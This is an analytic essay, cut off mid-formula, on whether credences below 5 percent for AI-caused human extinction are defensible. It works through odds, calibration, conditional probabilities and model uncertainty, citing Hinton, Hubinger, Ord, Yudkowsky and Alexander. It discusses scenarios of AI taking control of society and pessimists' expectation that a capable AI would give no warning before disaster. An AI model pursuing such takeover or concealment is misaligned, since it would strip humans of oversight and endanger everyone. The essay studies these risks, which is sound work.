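# Can an estimate of extinction risk below 5 percent be defended?

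## What does an estimate below 5 percent claim, and who says it is overconfident?

Human extinction is the death of every human being. Philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters have estimated its probability over various periods, and their estimates range from about one in a million to near certainty. Much of the disagreement now concerns artificial intelligence, because some people who build AI systems expect them to surpass human abilities and do not yet know how they would control them. Some people argue that nobody knows enough to put the chance of extinction below 5 percent, so any lower estimate is overconfident. Others give far lower estimates, and some refuse to give a number at all.

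The subject reached a wide public on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, resigned from Anthropic. In a post on X he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence here means an AI system smarter than the most capable humans. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what their builders intend), backed him in public. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that Hubinger wrote that people at the company do believe AI could kill all humans, and that he put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. In a follow-up quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he called the risk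 from present models low and said he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems.

The next day the BBC's Newsnight put Hubinger's figure to Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on machine learning. Hinton said that 10 percent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he also said it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1 percent, and that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. These last two remarks are hard to reconcile, and much of the argument over low figures is about whether both can be true.

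Some critics objected to the number itself. The engineer Jake Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that lay readers take "10%" from Anthropic's head of alignment science for an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no established field has a record of predicting one. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that Hinton's figure rests on neither science nor research. According to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*, a Chinese account of an interview with the Guardian, Hinton replied that he was not making a prediction but conveying that something extremely serious has a real chance of happening, and that nobody would get into a car with a 10 percent chance of overturning. If the number serves only as a warning, it makes little sense to call it too high or too low. But Hubinger stated what he believes,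 and a belief can be badly out of line with the evidence.

### Credence, odds and overconfidence

Hubinger's figure is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. It does not measure how often worlds like this one end. Someone with a 10 percent credence in extinction thinks it is about as likely as drawing the only marked ball from an urn of ten.

A credence can also be stated as odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A credence of 5 percent is odds of 1 to 19, 10 percent is 1 to 9, and 1 percent is 1 to 99. Odds are useful here because percentages make low figures look closer together than they are. Going from 5 percent to 1 percent divides the odds by a little more than five, and multiplying the odds at 5 percent by the same amount gives about 22 percent. A person who starts at 5 percent therefore needs equally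 strong evidence to move down to 1 percent or up to 22 percent.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. If a forecaster gives 5 percent to each of 200 separate events and about ten of them occur, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. If thirty occur, the forecaster was overconfident, because the estimates were too close to zero. No such series exists for human extinction. Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction in the next ten years at 1 percent, another puts it at 10 percent, and humanity survives. The first person gave survival a probability of 99 percent and the second gave it 90 percent, so the outcome favors the first by a factor of only 1.1, which is almost no evidence about who was the better judge.

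Calling an extinction estimate overconfident therefore means that it is closer to 0 or 1 than the person's evidence, or their record on other questions, can support. High estimates can be overconfident too. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the chance of doom at 99.99 percent (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*), which leaves a one in ten thousand chance of a good outcome. Anyone who rejects estimates of doom below 5 percent because nobody knows enough should explain why, given the same ignorance, someone could put the chance of survival below 5 percent.

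### Four things that a figure leaves open

People in the field often give their estimates as a p(doom), the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Scribner observes that some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Two people with the same expectations may therefore give a p(doom) of 4 percent and 12 percent. To compare two estimates, a reader needs to know what outcome, cause, and period each one covers, and whether the speaker assumes that someone builds superintelligence.

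Most of the confusion about these estimates concerns the outcome. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects, for instance a world in which AI systems take control and people live on without any say in their future. Because the category includes extinction, its probability is at least as high as that of extinction, and may be much higher. Speakers move between the two. Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, wrote in the days after Coxon's resignation of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", as quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. Hinton's best-known range, 10 to 20 percent, has also been given for both outcomes. In an earlier interview, covered in Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, he gave it as the chance that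 AI systems "will take over". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, an account of the September dispute, gives it as his estimate of extinction.

| Speaker | Figure | Outcome | Period stated | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | over 10% | all humans killed | a decade | CBS News |
| Hinton on Newsnight | 10% "not unreasonable" | all humans killed | a decade | NDTV |
| Hinton to the Guardian | 10–20% | extinction | the coming decades | DoNews |
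| Hinton, earlier | 10–20% | AI takes control | none | Fortune |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none | Axios |

Only the first two rows are answers to the same question. Amodei did not say what share of the very bad outcomes would leave nobody alive, so his 25 percent is compatible with a 20 percent or a 2 percent credence in extinction.

All the figures in the table are for risk from AI. The older literature on existential risk mostly gave totals that also covered nuclear war, engineered pandemics and dangers nobody has thought of yet. A person who puts the risk from AI at 2 percent and from everything else at 4 percent is below 5 percent for AI but above it for the total.

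Whether an estimate falls below 5 percent can depend on the period it covers, as a figure unrelated to AI shows. In *The End of the World* (1996), the philosopher John Leslie put humanity's chance of avoiding extinction over the next five centuries at perhaps 70 percent. If the remaining 30 percent is spread evenly over time, it comes to about 7 percent per century and 0.7 percent per decade, so the same opinion is above 5 percent for a century and far below it for a decade. People who fear AI mostly reject the even spread. Coxon, quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, described a consensus at Anthropic that "the next year or two is crunch time for humanity". Someone who thinks the danger is concentrated in the next few years might give almost the same figure for ten years as for a hundred.

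The condition is the easiest of the four to overlook. Write S for "someone builds superintelligence in the period" and E for "AI causes human extinction in the period". The overall probability of E has two parts:

P(E) = P(E given S) × P(S) + P(E given not-S) × P(not-S)

Suppose a researcher thinks superintelligence has a 40 percent chance of arriving and a 10 percent chance of causing extinction if it does. The risk from superintelligence is then 0.10 × 0.40, or 4 percent. If the researcher also thinks weaker AI systems are very unlikely to kill everyone, the total stays near 4 percent. The risk in a world without superintelligence would have to be about 1.7 percent to raise the total to 5. A colleague with the same beliefs, asked how dangerous superintelligence would be if it arrived, answers 10 percent. Reported side by side, the two seem to disagree about whether the risk is below 5 percent,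 but they have answered different questions. A third person who shares their view of the danger but thinks arrival is 60 percent likely gets a total of about 6 percent, only because they expect AI to progress faster.

The same formula shows what Hubinger's statement implies. He gave an overall figure for the decade and said the danger came from superintelligence, not present models. Unless he is certain that superintelligence will arrive within ten years, he must put the chance of extinction given its arrival above 10 percent. If he thought its arrival had a 50 percent chance, that figure would have to exceed 20 percent. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same week, made a conditional claim. Axios quotes him as expecting a permanent loss of control if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", and as adding that "most people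 could die" in that case. This gives no figure for extinction, because he didn't say how likely people are to build it that way and he spoke of most people dying rather than everyone.

An estimate below 5 percent may reflect confidence that people will keep control of very capable AI. It may also reflect doubt that such AI will exist by the date in question, or a belief that some people would survive even a hostile takeover. A critic who calls the estimate overconfident has to say which of these judgments is overconfident.

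### Where the claim comes from

The claim that low estimates are untenable predates the present alarm about AI, and its first well-known version set the minimum well above 5 percent. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) surveyed the ways in which accelerating technology might destroy humanity or its prospects, and gave his subjective opinion that setting the probability of an existential disaster below 25 percent would be misguided. That figure covers all causes together, includes disasters that leave survivors, and has no end date, so a 3 percent estimate of extinction from AI this century does not contradict it. Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk* is milder. It describes estimates of 10 to 20 percent for total existential risk this century as "fairly typical among those who have examined the issue", and allows that the most reasonable estimate might be substantially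 higher or lower. He has also pointed to a possible bias in such collections of opinions, since people who think the risk is large are more likely to write books about it.

Toby Ord, also a philosopher at Oxford, published the most detailed set of figures in *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six from all causes and about one in ten from AI that is not aligned with human values. People often and rightly cite Ord in support of high estimates, but he did not argue for a minimum. He described his figures as showing the right order of magnitude and wrote that each could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI that means a range from about 3 percent to 30 percent, so the lower end is under 5 percent even though existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction. The total is more likely to stay above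 5 percent, because it includes other risks. Ord gave about one in thirty to unforeseen dangers created by humans and about one in fifty to a group of lesser ones such as nanotechnology and lasting dystopia. If these two risks are independent, together they come to slightly more than 5 percent, before counting engineered pandemics. A reader who accepts Ord's other figures but sees no risk from AI would therefore still put the chance of existential catastrophe from all causes above 5 percent.

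The 5 percent line appears explicitly in a comment from about 2011 on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk. The comment reads in part: "Existential risks from AI are not under 5%." Its writer is apparently Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to argue that advanced AI would be dangerous by default; another participant calls him Eliezer in a reply. He was answering a post titled *People neglect small probability events*, which explains much about why he chose a threshold of this size.

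That post starts from a puzzle of 1713. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if this happens on the first toss, and the payment doubles with each further toss needed. The expected payment is infinite, yet nobody would give much to play. Nicholas Bernoulli suggested that people treat a run of more than five tosses, which has a chance of about 3 percent, as "morally impossible" and ignore it. Experimenters later offered people shortened versions of the gamble for euros. Once the smallest probability dropped below one in sixteen and the largest prize rose above 16 euros, people offered much the same sums however large the top prize became. The economist Robin Hanson, whom the post quotes, doubted that a general neglect of chances under 5 percent could explain the result, and suspected that people limit how many possibilities they consider at once. The post still concludes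 that many people who seem to dispute the size of the risk from AI may be discarding anything below some threshold.

Yudkowsky's comment is advice on how to argue with such people. He says he keeps telling colleagues at the Singularity Institute, the research organization he had co-founded, never to answer "AI risks are small" with "but a small probability is still worth addressing". He thinks that reply sounds like an attempt to shut down the debate over probability, and like something people say when their case is weak. He writes that a claim that the risk is under 5 percent works "in emotional practice" as a knockdown argument, so one should counter it directly. Another commenter replied that this would be easier with a post summarizing the evidence, including the arguments for a very rapid rise in AI capability, and asked him or someone else at the institute to write one. In the comment,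 Yudkowsky asserts a probability and gives a reason for contesting lower ones in public, but he doesn't show how he derived the number. It may still be right, but readers can't check it from the comment. The choice of 5 percent seems to rest at least as much on how listeners react as on any calculation about machines.

The phrase "wildly overconfident" comes from a different LessWrong exchange, about a much smaller estimate. The historian Richard Carrier, answering questions about AI risk, had put the probability of human extinction from one type of badly designed AI at less than 10^-20, or one in a hundred billion billion. A commenter called some of his probabilities wildly overconfident. Five percent is five billion billion times larger than 10^-20. Carrier's figure was so low partly because he had defined this type of AI as one that causes deaths and disasters but over which people prevail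 quickly, as they did after the Titanic or Three Mile Island. Another commenter noted that the chance of humans losing may indeed be very small in a case defined as one that humans win.

### A weak claim and a strong one

These episodes contain two claims that people often confuse. The weak claim is that tiny figures are indefensible, because nobody understands future AI well enough to put the chance of extinction at one in a billion, let alone one in 10^20. The strong claim is that every figure under 5 percent is indefensible. Someone who estimates 2 percent can accept the weak claim and reject the strong one.

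Most of the well-known statements support something closer to the weak claim. In the interview that Fortune covered, Hinton called the probability of an AI takeover "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%", and said nearly all experts can agree on that. His Newsnight remark that it is foolish to assume 1 percent is firmer and concerns extinction, but it does not rule out estimates between 1 and 5 percent. Calling 10 percent "not unreasonable" does not count against 3 percent either, since two different estimates can both be reasonable. Hubinger reported his own credence without saying that lower ones were wrong. Among them, only Yudkowsky drew the line at 5 percent for AI, while Bostrom's threshold of 25 percent applied to a much broader question.

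Some writers defend even lower minimums. *the basic argument for ai safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1 percent chance of superintelligence within five years. An objector replies that the starting estimate for any given decade should be far below 1 percent, and that current language models give little reason to change it. Even if the post is right, its minimum is for the arrival of superintelligence, not for extinction. If the risk of extinction given superintelligence is 10 percent, the minimum extinction risk for those five years is 0.1 percent. That is enough to rule out a number like Carrier's, but it is only a fiftieth of the 5 percent needed to establish the strong claim.

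Ignorance by itself does not close that gap. In the thread under Yudkowsky's comment, one participant argued that if history could be run many times, the share of Earths destroyed by machines might turn out very low, very high or anywhere between, and that claiming to know the answer would be overconfident. Another replied that "we don't know with very much confidence" is a statement about the standard deviation, the spread of the possible answers, and not about the mean. The reply is correct, but it does not settle which mean is reasonable. Two people can be equally unsure of the true share and still hold different averages, such as 2 percent and 20 percent, depending on how much weight each gives to the worlds in which the danger is large. Defenders of the strong claim have to show that this weight cannot reasonably be small. They usually appeal to model uncertainty, the chance that the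 reasoning behind a low figure is itself mistaken.

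## Why would a figure below 5 percent be overconfident?

Suppose someone has read the case for alarm about AI, found it weak, and settled on a credence of 0.5 percent that AI will cause human extinction this century. A pessimist can grant that this person reasoned well and still object to the number. Careful people are often wrong about new technology, and if the pessimists are right, the risk is far higher than 0.5 percent. The person's overall credence has to account for that possibility.

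A short formula shows how much it adds. Let w be the credence that the pessimists' account is right, q the risk of extinction if it is, and r the risk if it is not. The total risk p is

p = wq + (1 − w)r

The total risk of extinction is at least the probability that the pessimists are right multiplied by the risk their account implies. If their account implies a 50 percent risk, a total under 5 percent requires the probability that they are right to be under 10 percent. If it implies a 20 percent risk, that probability has to be under 25 percent. Any risk that remains if the pessimists are wrong lowers these limits.

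| Risk if the pessimists are right (q) | w must be below, if r is 0 | w must be below, if r is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 44% |
| 20% | 25% | 21% |
| 50% | 10% | 8% |
| 90% | 5.6% | 4.5% |

If q is 50 percent, the person who started at 0.5 percent can set w no higher than 1 percent, so they have to be at least 99 percent sure that the pessimists are wrong.

*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a real calculation of this kind. Its author used a chain of claims about AI to estimate a risk of 42.22 percent. Superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments, had given a median estimate of 0.88 percent for the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. The author trusted the forecasters more, so gave their estimate a weight of 60 percent and the chain of claims 40 percent, and got 0.4 × 42.22 + 0.6 × 0.88,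 or 17.42 percent. To get below 5 percent, the author would have had to cut the weight on the chain of claims to just under 10 percent.

The post says that its weights are largely arbitrary and that one could also average on a logarithmic scale. With the same weights, averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 4.9 percent, so the choice of averaging method alone can decide whether an estimate falls below 5 percent. A similar choice affects *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, in which Bates put the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6 percent and argued that "means are misleading" when estimates span several orders of magnitude. A commenter replied with an example in which a fair coin decides which of two biased coins to toss next. One lands heads 99 percent of the time and the other 1 percent. The chance of heads on the second toss is 50 percent, the ordinary average of 99 and 1. The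 geometric average, the square root of their product, gives about 10 percent for heads and about 10 percent for tails, which can't both be right. The commenter calculated that ordinary averaging would raise Bates's estimate from 1.6 percent to 9.65 percent.

I think the commenter's point carries over to w.

If w is the probability that one of two accounts is true, the ordinary average is correct, as it is for the coins. A person can therefore believe the risk is probably tiny and still need a substantial credence in extinction, because the risk is large in a minority of cases. A logarithmic average may still suit the different task of combining two people's opinions when neither is simply right.

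Both w and q depend on how the pessimists' account is defined. In a vague version, developers may lose control of some powerful system. Then w could be 50 percent, but q might be only 5 percent, because most such losses would leave people alive. In a detailed version, superintelligence arrives soon, pursues its own goals and has no use for people. Then q is close to 100 percent, but every added detail lowers w. Either version can yield a total of 2 or 3 percent. People get much higher totals if they take w from the vague version, because it is easy to believe, and q from the detailed one.

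A w under 10 percent means expecting to be right in more than nine out of ten disputes like this one. That much confidence is ordinary for someone who has found a false premise in the other side's case, but it is harder to justify when the other side knows the subject and has already heard the objection. Hanania cites a December 2024 survey in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* in which a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 25 percent or more, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or less. The share of researchers who hold a view is not the probability that they are right, and disempowerment can leave everyone alive. Still, anyone who gives the worried quarter a very low w should be able to say what those researchers have missed.

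### When the argument for safety may be wrong

Toby Ord worked on a related problem long before *The Precipice*. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered a scientific report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That number assumes that the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The probability that a reader needs is

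P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it does, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

Serious flaws are at least that common. The paper cites an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Good physicists make large mistakes too. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

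The paper's main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth by creating a black hole, or a kind of "strange matter" that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. Physicists calculated that the risk from strange matter at the Brookhaven collider in New York was below two in a billion per year. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in ten thousand chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere was about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the stated risk.

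The Brookhaven safety case contained an error. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays have long produced similar collisions without destroying the Earth. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however dangerous such collisions are. They corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the safety case's conclusion held up.

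Physicists gave three arguments that black holes from the larger collider at CERN in Geneva would not be dangerous. Several theories imply that a tiny black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not, it would have to shed its electric charge quickly to be dangerous, and known physics suggests that it could not. Even if it could, any black hole able to swallow the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument applies if the previous one fails, which makes a fatal flaw in the whole defense less likely. Michelangelo Mangano, who helped write this analysis, spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10^-40. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which records the remark, objects that the estimate is far more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen.

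Ord and colleagues calculated what someone would have to believe to accept the risk from CERN's collider. With 6.5 billion people alive, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths allows a probability of disaster of about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument has a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be under 0.15 percent. They saw no good argument for a number that low, and called for more analysis. The collider has since run for years without harm, but someone who put the risk at one in a million would also have expected this, so its record hardly helps to choose between that figure and 10^-40.

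This reasoning is very effective against tiny estimates but much less so against estimates near 5 percent. The paper itself notes that allowing for a flawed argument may turn 0.001 percent into 0.002 percent, but turns 10 percent into only 10.001 percent. To raise a negligible estimate to 5 percent, the chance of a flaw multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw must come to 5 percent. In the paper's example, that product is one in a million, which is 50,000 times too small. Even if the chance of a flaw were 1 percent and every flaw meant extinction, the total would be only about 1 percent.

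Arguments that AI is safe are much weaker than the arguments about colliders, so the chance of a flaw may be far higher than 1 percent. But a flaw in someone's argument does not make the pessimists right. Suppose a person expects no superintelligence this century because computer chips will become too expensive, but admits a 40 percent chance that this argument is wrong. If it is wrong, superintelligence may arrive and its developers may still keep control of it. Say the pessimists are right in a quarter of the cases where the argument is wrong, and extinction follows in half of the cases where they are right. The added risk is 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 5 percent. Someone who gives the chip argument the same 40 percent chance of being wrong, but thinks the pessimists are right in a tenth of those cases, gets 2 percent.

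Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about an estimate of one in a billion should raise it, because almost any alternative is higher. This argument is weaker for a 2 percent estimate, which doubt could also lower, since the person might have taken a bad argument for doom too seriously. A 2 percent estimate may also include the doubt already. If someone reached it by giving the pessimists a w of 4 percent and a q of 50 percent, a critic has to show that 4 percent is too low, rather than simply tell them to add something for model uncertainty.

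### One in a million and one in fifty

Scott Alexander made a similar case with fewer formulas in *On Overconfidence* (2015), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. The Global Priorities Project had published a calculator that let users enter their own probability of dangerous superintelligence within a century. The lowest option was 0.01 percent, and people complained that this was too high. One of them put the chance of even human-level AI this century at one in a million or less.

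Alexander replied that anyone with that credence should expect to be wrong about only one such prediction in a million. At 25 to a page, a million predictions about the future of technology would fill 27 books as long as *War and Peace*. He also showed that a single neglected possibility can easily be more likely than one in a million. If genetic engineers have a 1 percent chance of producing people far cleverer than any now alive, and those people have a 1 percent chance of inventing human-level AI, the total chance is already at least one in ten thousand.

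Tiny probabilities are fine when a good model supports them. A lottery player who knows how many tickets there are and how the draw works can put the chance of winning below one in a million. But the model has to be right. Alexander describes investment bankers who, just before the financial crisis of 2007, put the chance of their trading strategy missing its targets in a given year at one in 10^135.

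Alexander's test is much easier to pass at 2 percent. Someone with that credence expects to be wrong once in 50 predictions, and 50 predictions fill two pages. Alexander mentions that people who claim one-in-a-million certainty are wrong about 5 percent of the time, but that is their error rate on true-or-false trivia questions, and it matches the 5 percent line only by coincidence.

His own estimate in the essay is below 5 percent. He got about 4 percent by multiplying three probabilities from a survey of leading AI researchers: a 70 percent chance of human-level AI within a century, a 50 percent chance that superintelligence would follow, and a 10 percent chance of existential catastrophe given human-level AI. But as he describes the survey, the 10 percent is conditional only on human-level AI, so the 50 percent should drop out and the result should be 7 percent. One in a million looks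 absurd next to either figure. Whether the estimate is above or below 5 percent depends on whether the 50 percent is included, and general warnings about overconfidence don't help settle that.

*X-Risk Agnosticism*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from the pessimists' premise but arrives at a lower range. Its author doesn't know whether to trust humanity's record of survival, expert opinion or the arguments about each danger, and so gives some credence to each. Some of these approaches imply a high risk, and the author sees no single objection that would defeat them all. The author concludes that anything from 0.1 to 5 percent is a reasonable credence in existential catastrophe this century from all causes, leans toward 1 percent, and considers figures above 5 percent "more extreme". If the approaches that imply a high risk put it at 50 percent, a total of 1 percent gives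 them a combined weight of at most 2 percent. That may be too little for approaches the author calls reasonable, but the author describes the numbers as basically made up and doesn't defend them as exact.

### Aliens, prophecies and frightening stories

If doubt about one's own reasoning can justify a high estimate of extinction risk from AI, it might seem to justify a high estimate for almost any risk. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* compares the danger from AI with an alien invasion, which could also end humanity and which governments mostly ignore. It points out that if its writers announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, people would ask for the evidence before giving the number any weight.

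This objection doesn't defeat the formula, because the formula doesn't set the value of w. A person can give an imminent alien invasion a w of one in a million, since nobody has seen any aliens or has a particular reason to expect them. Companies, however, are trying to build superintelligence, and some of the people doing the work say they don't know how to control it. Ord and colleagues discuss a similar worry, that their method would forbid someone to drop a pencil because nobody can prove it harmless. They reply that without a plausible mechanism for disaster, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world as dropping it. Their reply answers the question of what to do, and it also shows that a w above zero can be too small to matter. But once a defender of the 5 percent line says AI deserves a larger w than aliens do, the argument rests on evidence about AI and no longer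 on ignorance.

Prophecies of the end of the world are a harder comparison, because many people have believed them and none has come true. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* replies that most of the prophets had little connection to any relevant science. Its author prefers to compare AI with other cases in which leading experts warned that their own field might cause human extinction, and finds only one, nuclear weapons. One case tells us very little about how often such warnings come true, but the reply does show that a person can dismiss the prophets' warnings without also dismissing Hinton's.

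Some critics call the argument a case of Pascal's mugging, in which someone demands action by describing an enormous harm with a minute probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. People do claim probabilities that high, but a critic who thinks those probabilities are inflated has no reason to accept this answer.

The claims might be inflated because the danger makes a good story. From the New World's *On the Reasonableness of Low Probabilities in Scaled Systems* argues that stories do well on blogs when others can answer them with further stories, while a demand for evidence tends to end the conversation. Someone who has read hundreds of such posts may give the pessimists a w of 10 percent when the evidence supports 0.1 percent. Adding up scenarios can lead to a related mistake. One reader of that essay said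 they got a low overall percentage by giving several specific disasters a small probability each, and wondered whether they did this only because they were reluctant to say zero. Ten scenarios at 0.5 percent each come to nearly 5 percent, even if no evidence supports any of them.

Familiarity can also distort w in the other direction, since people tend to give no probability to something they have never pictured. Alexander objected to the one-in-a-million estimates partly because the people who gave them had probably never considered the particular ways they might be wrong. A better check is whether an account predicts anything observable. Ord and colleagues recommend comparing an estimate's implications for smaller, more common disasters with what actually happens. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project that could allow this for AI, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook,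 in which AI systems forecast losses ranging from a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. The check works only against accounts that predict smaller disasters first. Some pessimists expect a capable AI to give no warning, so a decade without such disasters would be little evidence against their view.

### Coins and thresholds

From the New World also argues on mathematical grounds that people are wrong to infer a 1 or 5 percent chance of a vast, unprecedented disaster from the existence of smaller ones, because probabilities in large systems often approach 0 or 1. The chance that 20 fair coins all land heads is less than one in a million, and for 40 coins it is less than one in a trillion. Random networks behave similarly. If many points are linked at random, there is almost certainly no route that visits every point once until the number of links reaches a threshold, and soon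 after that there almost certainly is one. From the New World adds that every scientific and industrial revolution so far has run into diminishing returns well before anything like superintelligence.

The AI researcher Neel Nanda had already replied that a person's reasoning about a system is small in scale and can easily go wrong, however large the system is. The essay's author reports this reply but rejects it, arguing that well-supported patterns should stand until someone produces contrary evidence or a flaw in the method. The author thinks Nanda's reply is better suited to questions like the existence of God, where evidence is hard to collect.

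The coin example supports Nanda. Twenty heads in a row is a one-in-a-million event only if the coins are fair. If there is a 1 percent chance that the coins are two-headed, the chance of twenty heads is just over 1 percent. The network example also supports Nanda, because an observer who doesn't know whether the links have passed the threshold can't be sure about the route, however sharp the threshold is. Similarly, the real chance of an AI disaster might be close to 0 or close to 1, but a person who doesn't know which should have a credence somewhere in between.

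Nanda's reply doesn't establish a minimum of 5 percent, though. Someone who has examined the coins might put the chance of a trick at one in ten thousand. The history of diminishing returns is meant to provide that kind of evidence. Anyone who finds it convincing can reasonably have a low w, but it won't convince people who think AI differs from steam and electricity.

### The limit on certainty of doom

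The same formula limits high estimates. The chance of survival is at least (1 − w)(1 − r), the credence that the pessimists are wrong multiplied by the chance of survival in that case. If r is close to zero, anyone who puts extinction above 95 percent must give the skeptics less than about a 5 percent chance of being right. By Alexander's measure, Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent is like filling 400 pages with predictions and getting only one wrong. Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument lowers an extremely high estimate just as it raises an extremely low one.

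Alexander allows for the possibility that he is wrong in his own forecasts. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), he put the risk of doom at about 33 percent. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 25 percent chance that AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge work will arrive only after 2045, if at all. Part of that 25 percent reflects the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything", and part reflects the views of the AI as Normal Technology writers.

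Some pessimists deny that the two cases are alike. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* points out that people who were about 90 percent confident in February 2020 that covid would be a disaster were right, although the situation was very new. It also gives the example of a head of software security who thinks their company's system is almost certainly insecure. Being told that they don't fully understand the system would not reassure this person, because a system that nobody understands is probably insecure.

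The security example works because experience shows that poorly understood software usually has holes. For AI, the essay assumes that extinction is the default result of getting superhuman AI wrong. Someone who accepts that can be uncertain about nearly every detail and still expect doom, while someone equally uncertain who thinks mistakes usually lead to a failed product or a costly accident will conclude the opposite. The covid forecasters had much better grounds for their default because they could already see a virus spreading and killing people.

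### What follows from ignorance alone

The principle of indifference holds that someone with no reason to think one possibility more likely than another should give both the same probability. If the two possibilities are extinction and survival, the principle may seem to imply that a person with no idea what will happen should start from 50 percent.

But the result depends on how the possibilities are divided. If extinction, survival under human control and survival under AI control are equally likely, the probability of extinction is one third. If every number of survivors from zero to eight billion is equally likely, it is about one in eight billion. Getting 5 percent requires a list of exactly twenty equally likely outcomes, including extinction, and nobody has given a reason to prefer that list.

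Alexander discusses the same difficulty on Slate Star Codex, using the example of someone who claims that Hell has a 50 percent chance of existing because it either exists or doesn't. He compares the question to throwing a dart at a board. Hell requires a way to judge people, send the wicked to one place and punish them there, so it covers only a small part of the board. Skeptics can argue in the same way that extinction by AI is unlikely, since it requires a superintelligence with the wrong goals and the means to kill everyone, while pessimists can argue that survival is unlikely, since only a few of the goals a superintelligence might have would let people survive. Alexander warns that such arguments easily go wrong. Someone who counted eligible Americans could have given Hillary Clinton a one in 150 million chance of winning the 2016 election.

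Another problem is that the argument from ignorance gives different results for different periods. If ignorance about each of the next ten decades justified a risk of at least 5 percent per decade, the risk for the century would be at least 40 percent. If ignorance justified 5 percent for the century instead, an even spread would give each decade about 0.5 percent. People are no less ignorant about a decade than about a century, so ignorance can't set the figure at 5 percent.

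Axios reports that inside AI companies a 10 percent p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. The shorthand is harmless, but someone who uses 10 percent to mean "I don't know" has no grounds for telling someone else that 2 percent is too low. They would need evidence for that, such as how often similar dangers have materialized.

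## Do base rates support a figure far below 5 percent?

Good forecasters usually start from a base rate, which is how often an event has occurred in a reference class of past cases they treat as comparable. They then adjust it for what is special about the current case. People have faced dangers for a very long time, and none has killed everyone. The base rate for extinction therefore appears so low that a person who starts from it needs a strong reason to get anywhere near 5 percent.

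Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, calculated how high the risk from nature could be, given that humanity is still here. This risk covers asteroids, volcanoes and every other hazard that early humans also faced, including hazards that nobody has identified. The calculation assumes a constant yearly extinction rate μ, so the probability of surviving for t years is

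P(survival to t) = e^(−μt)

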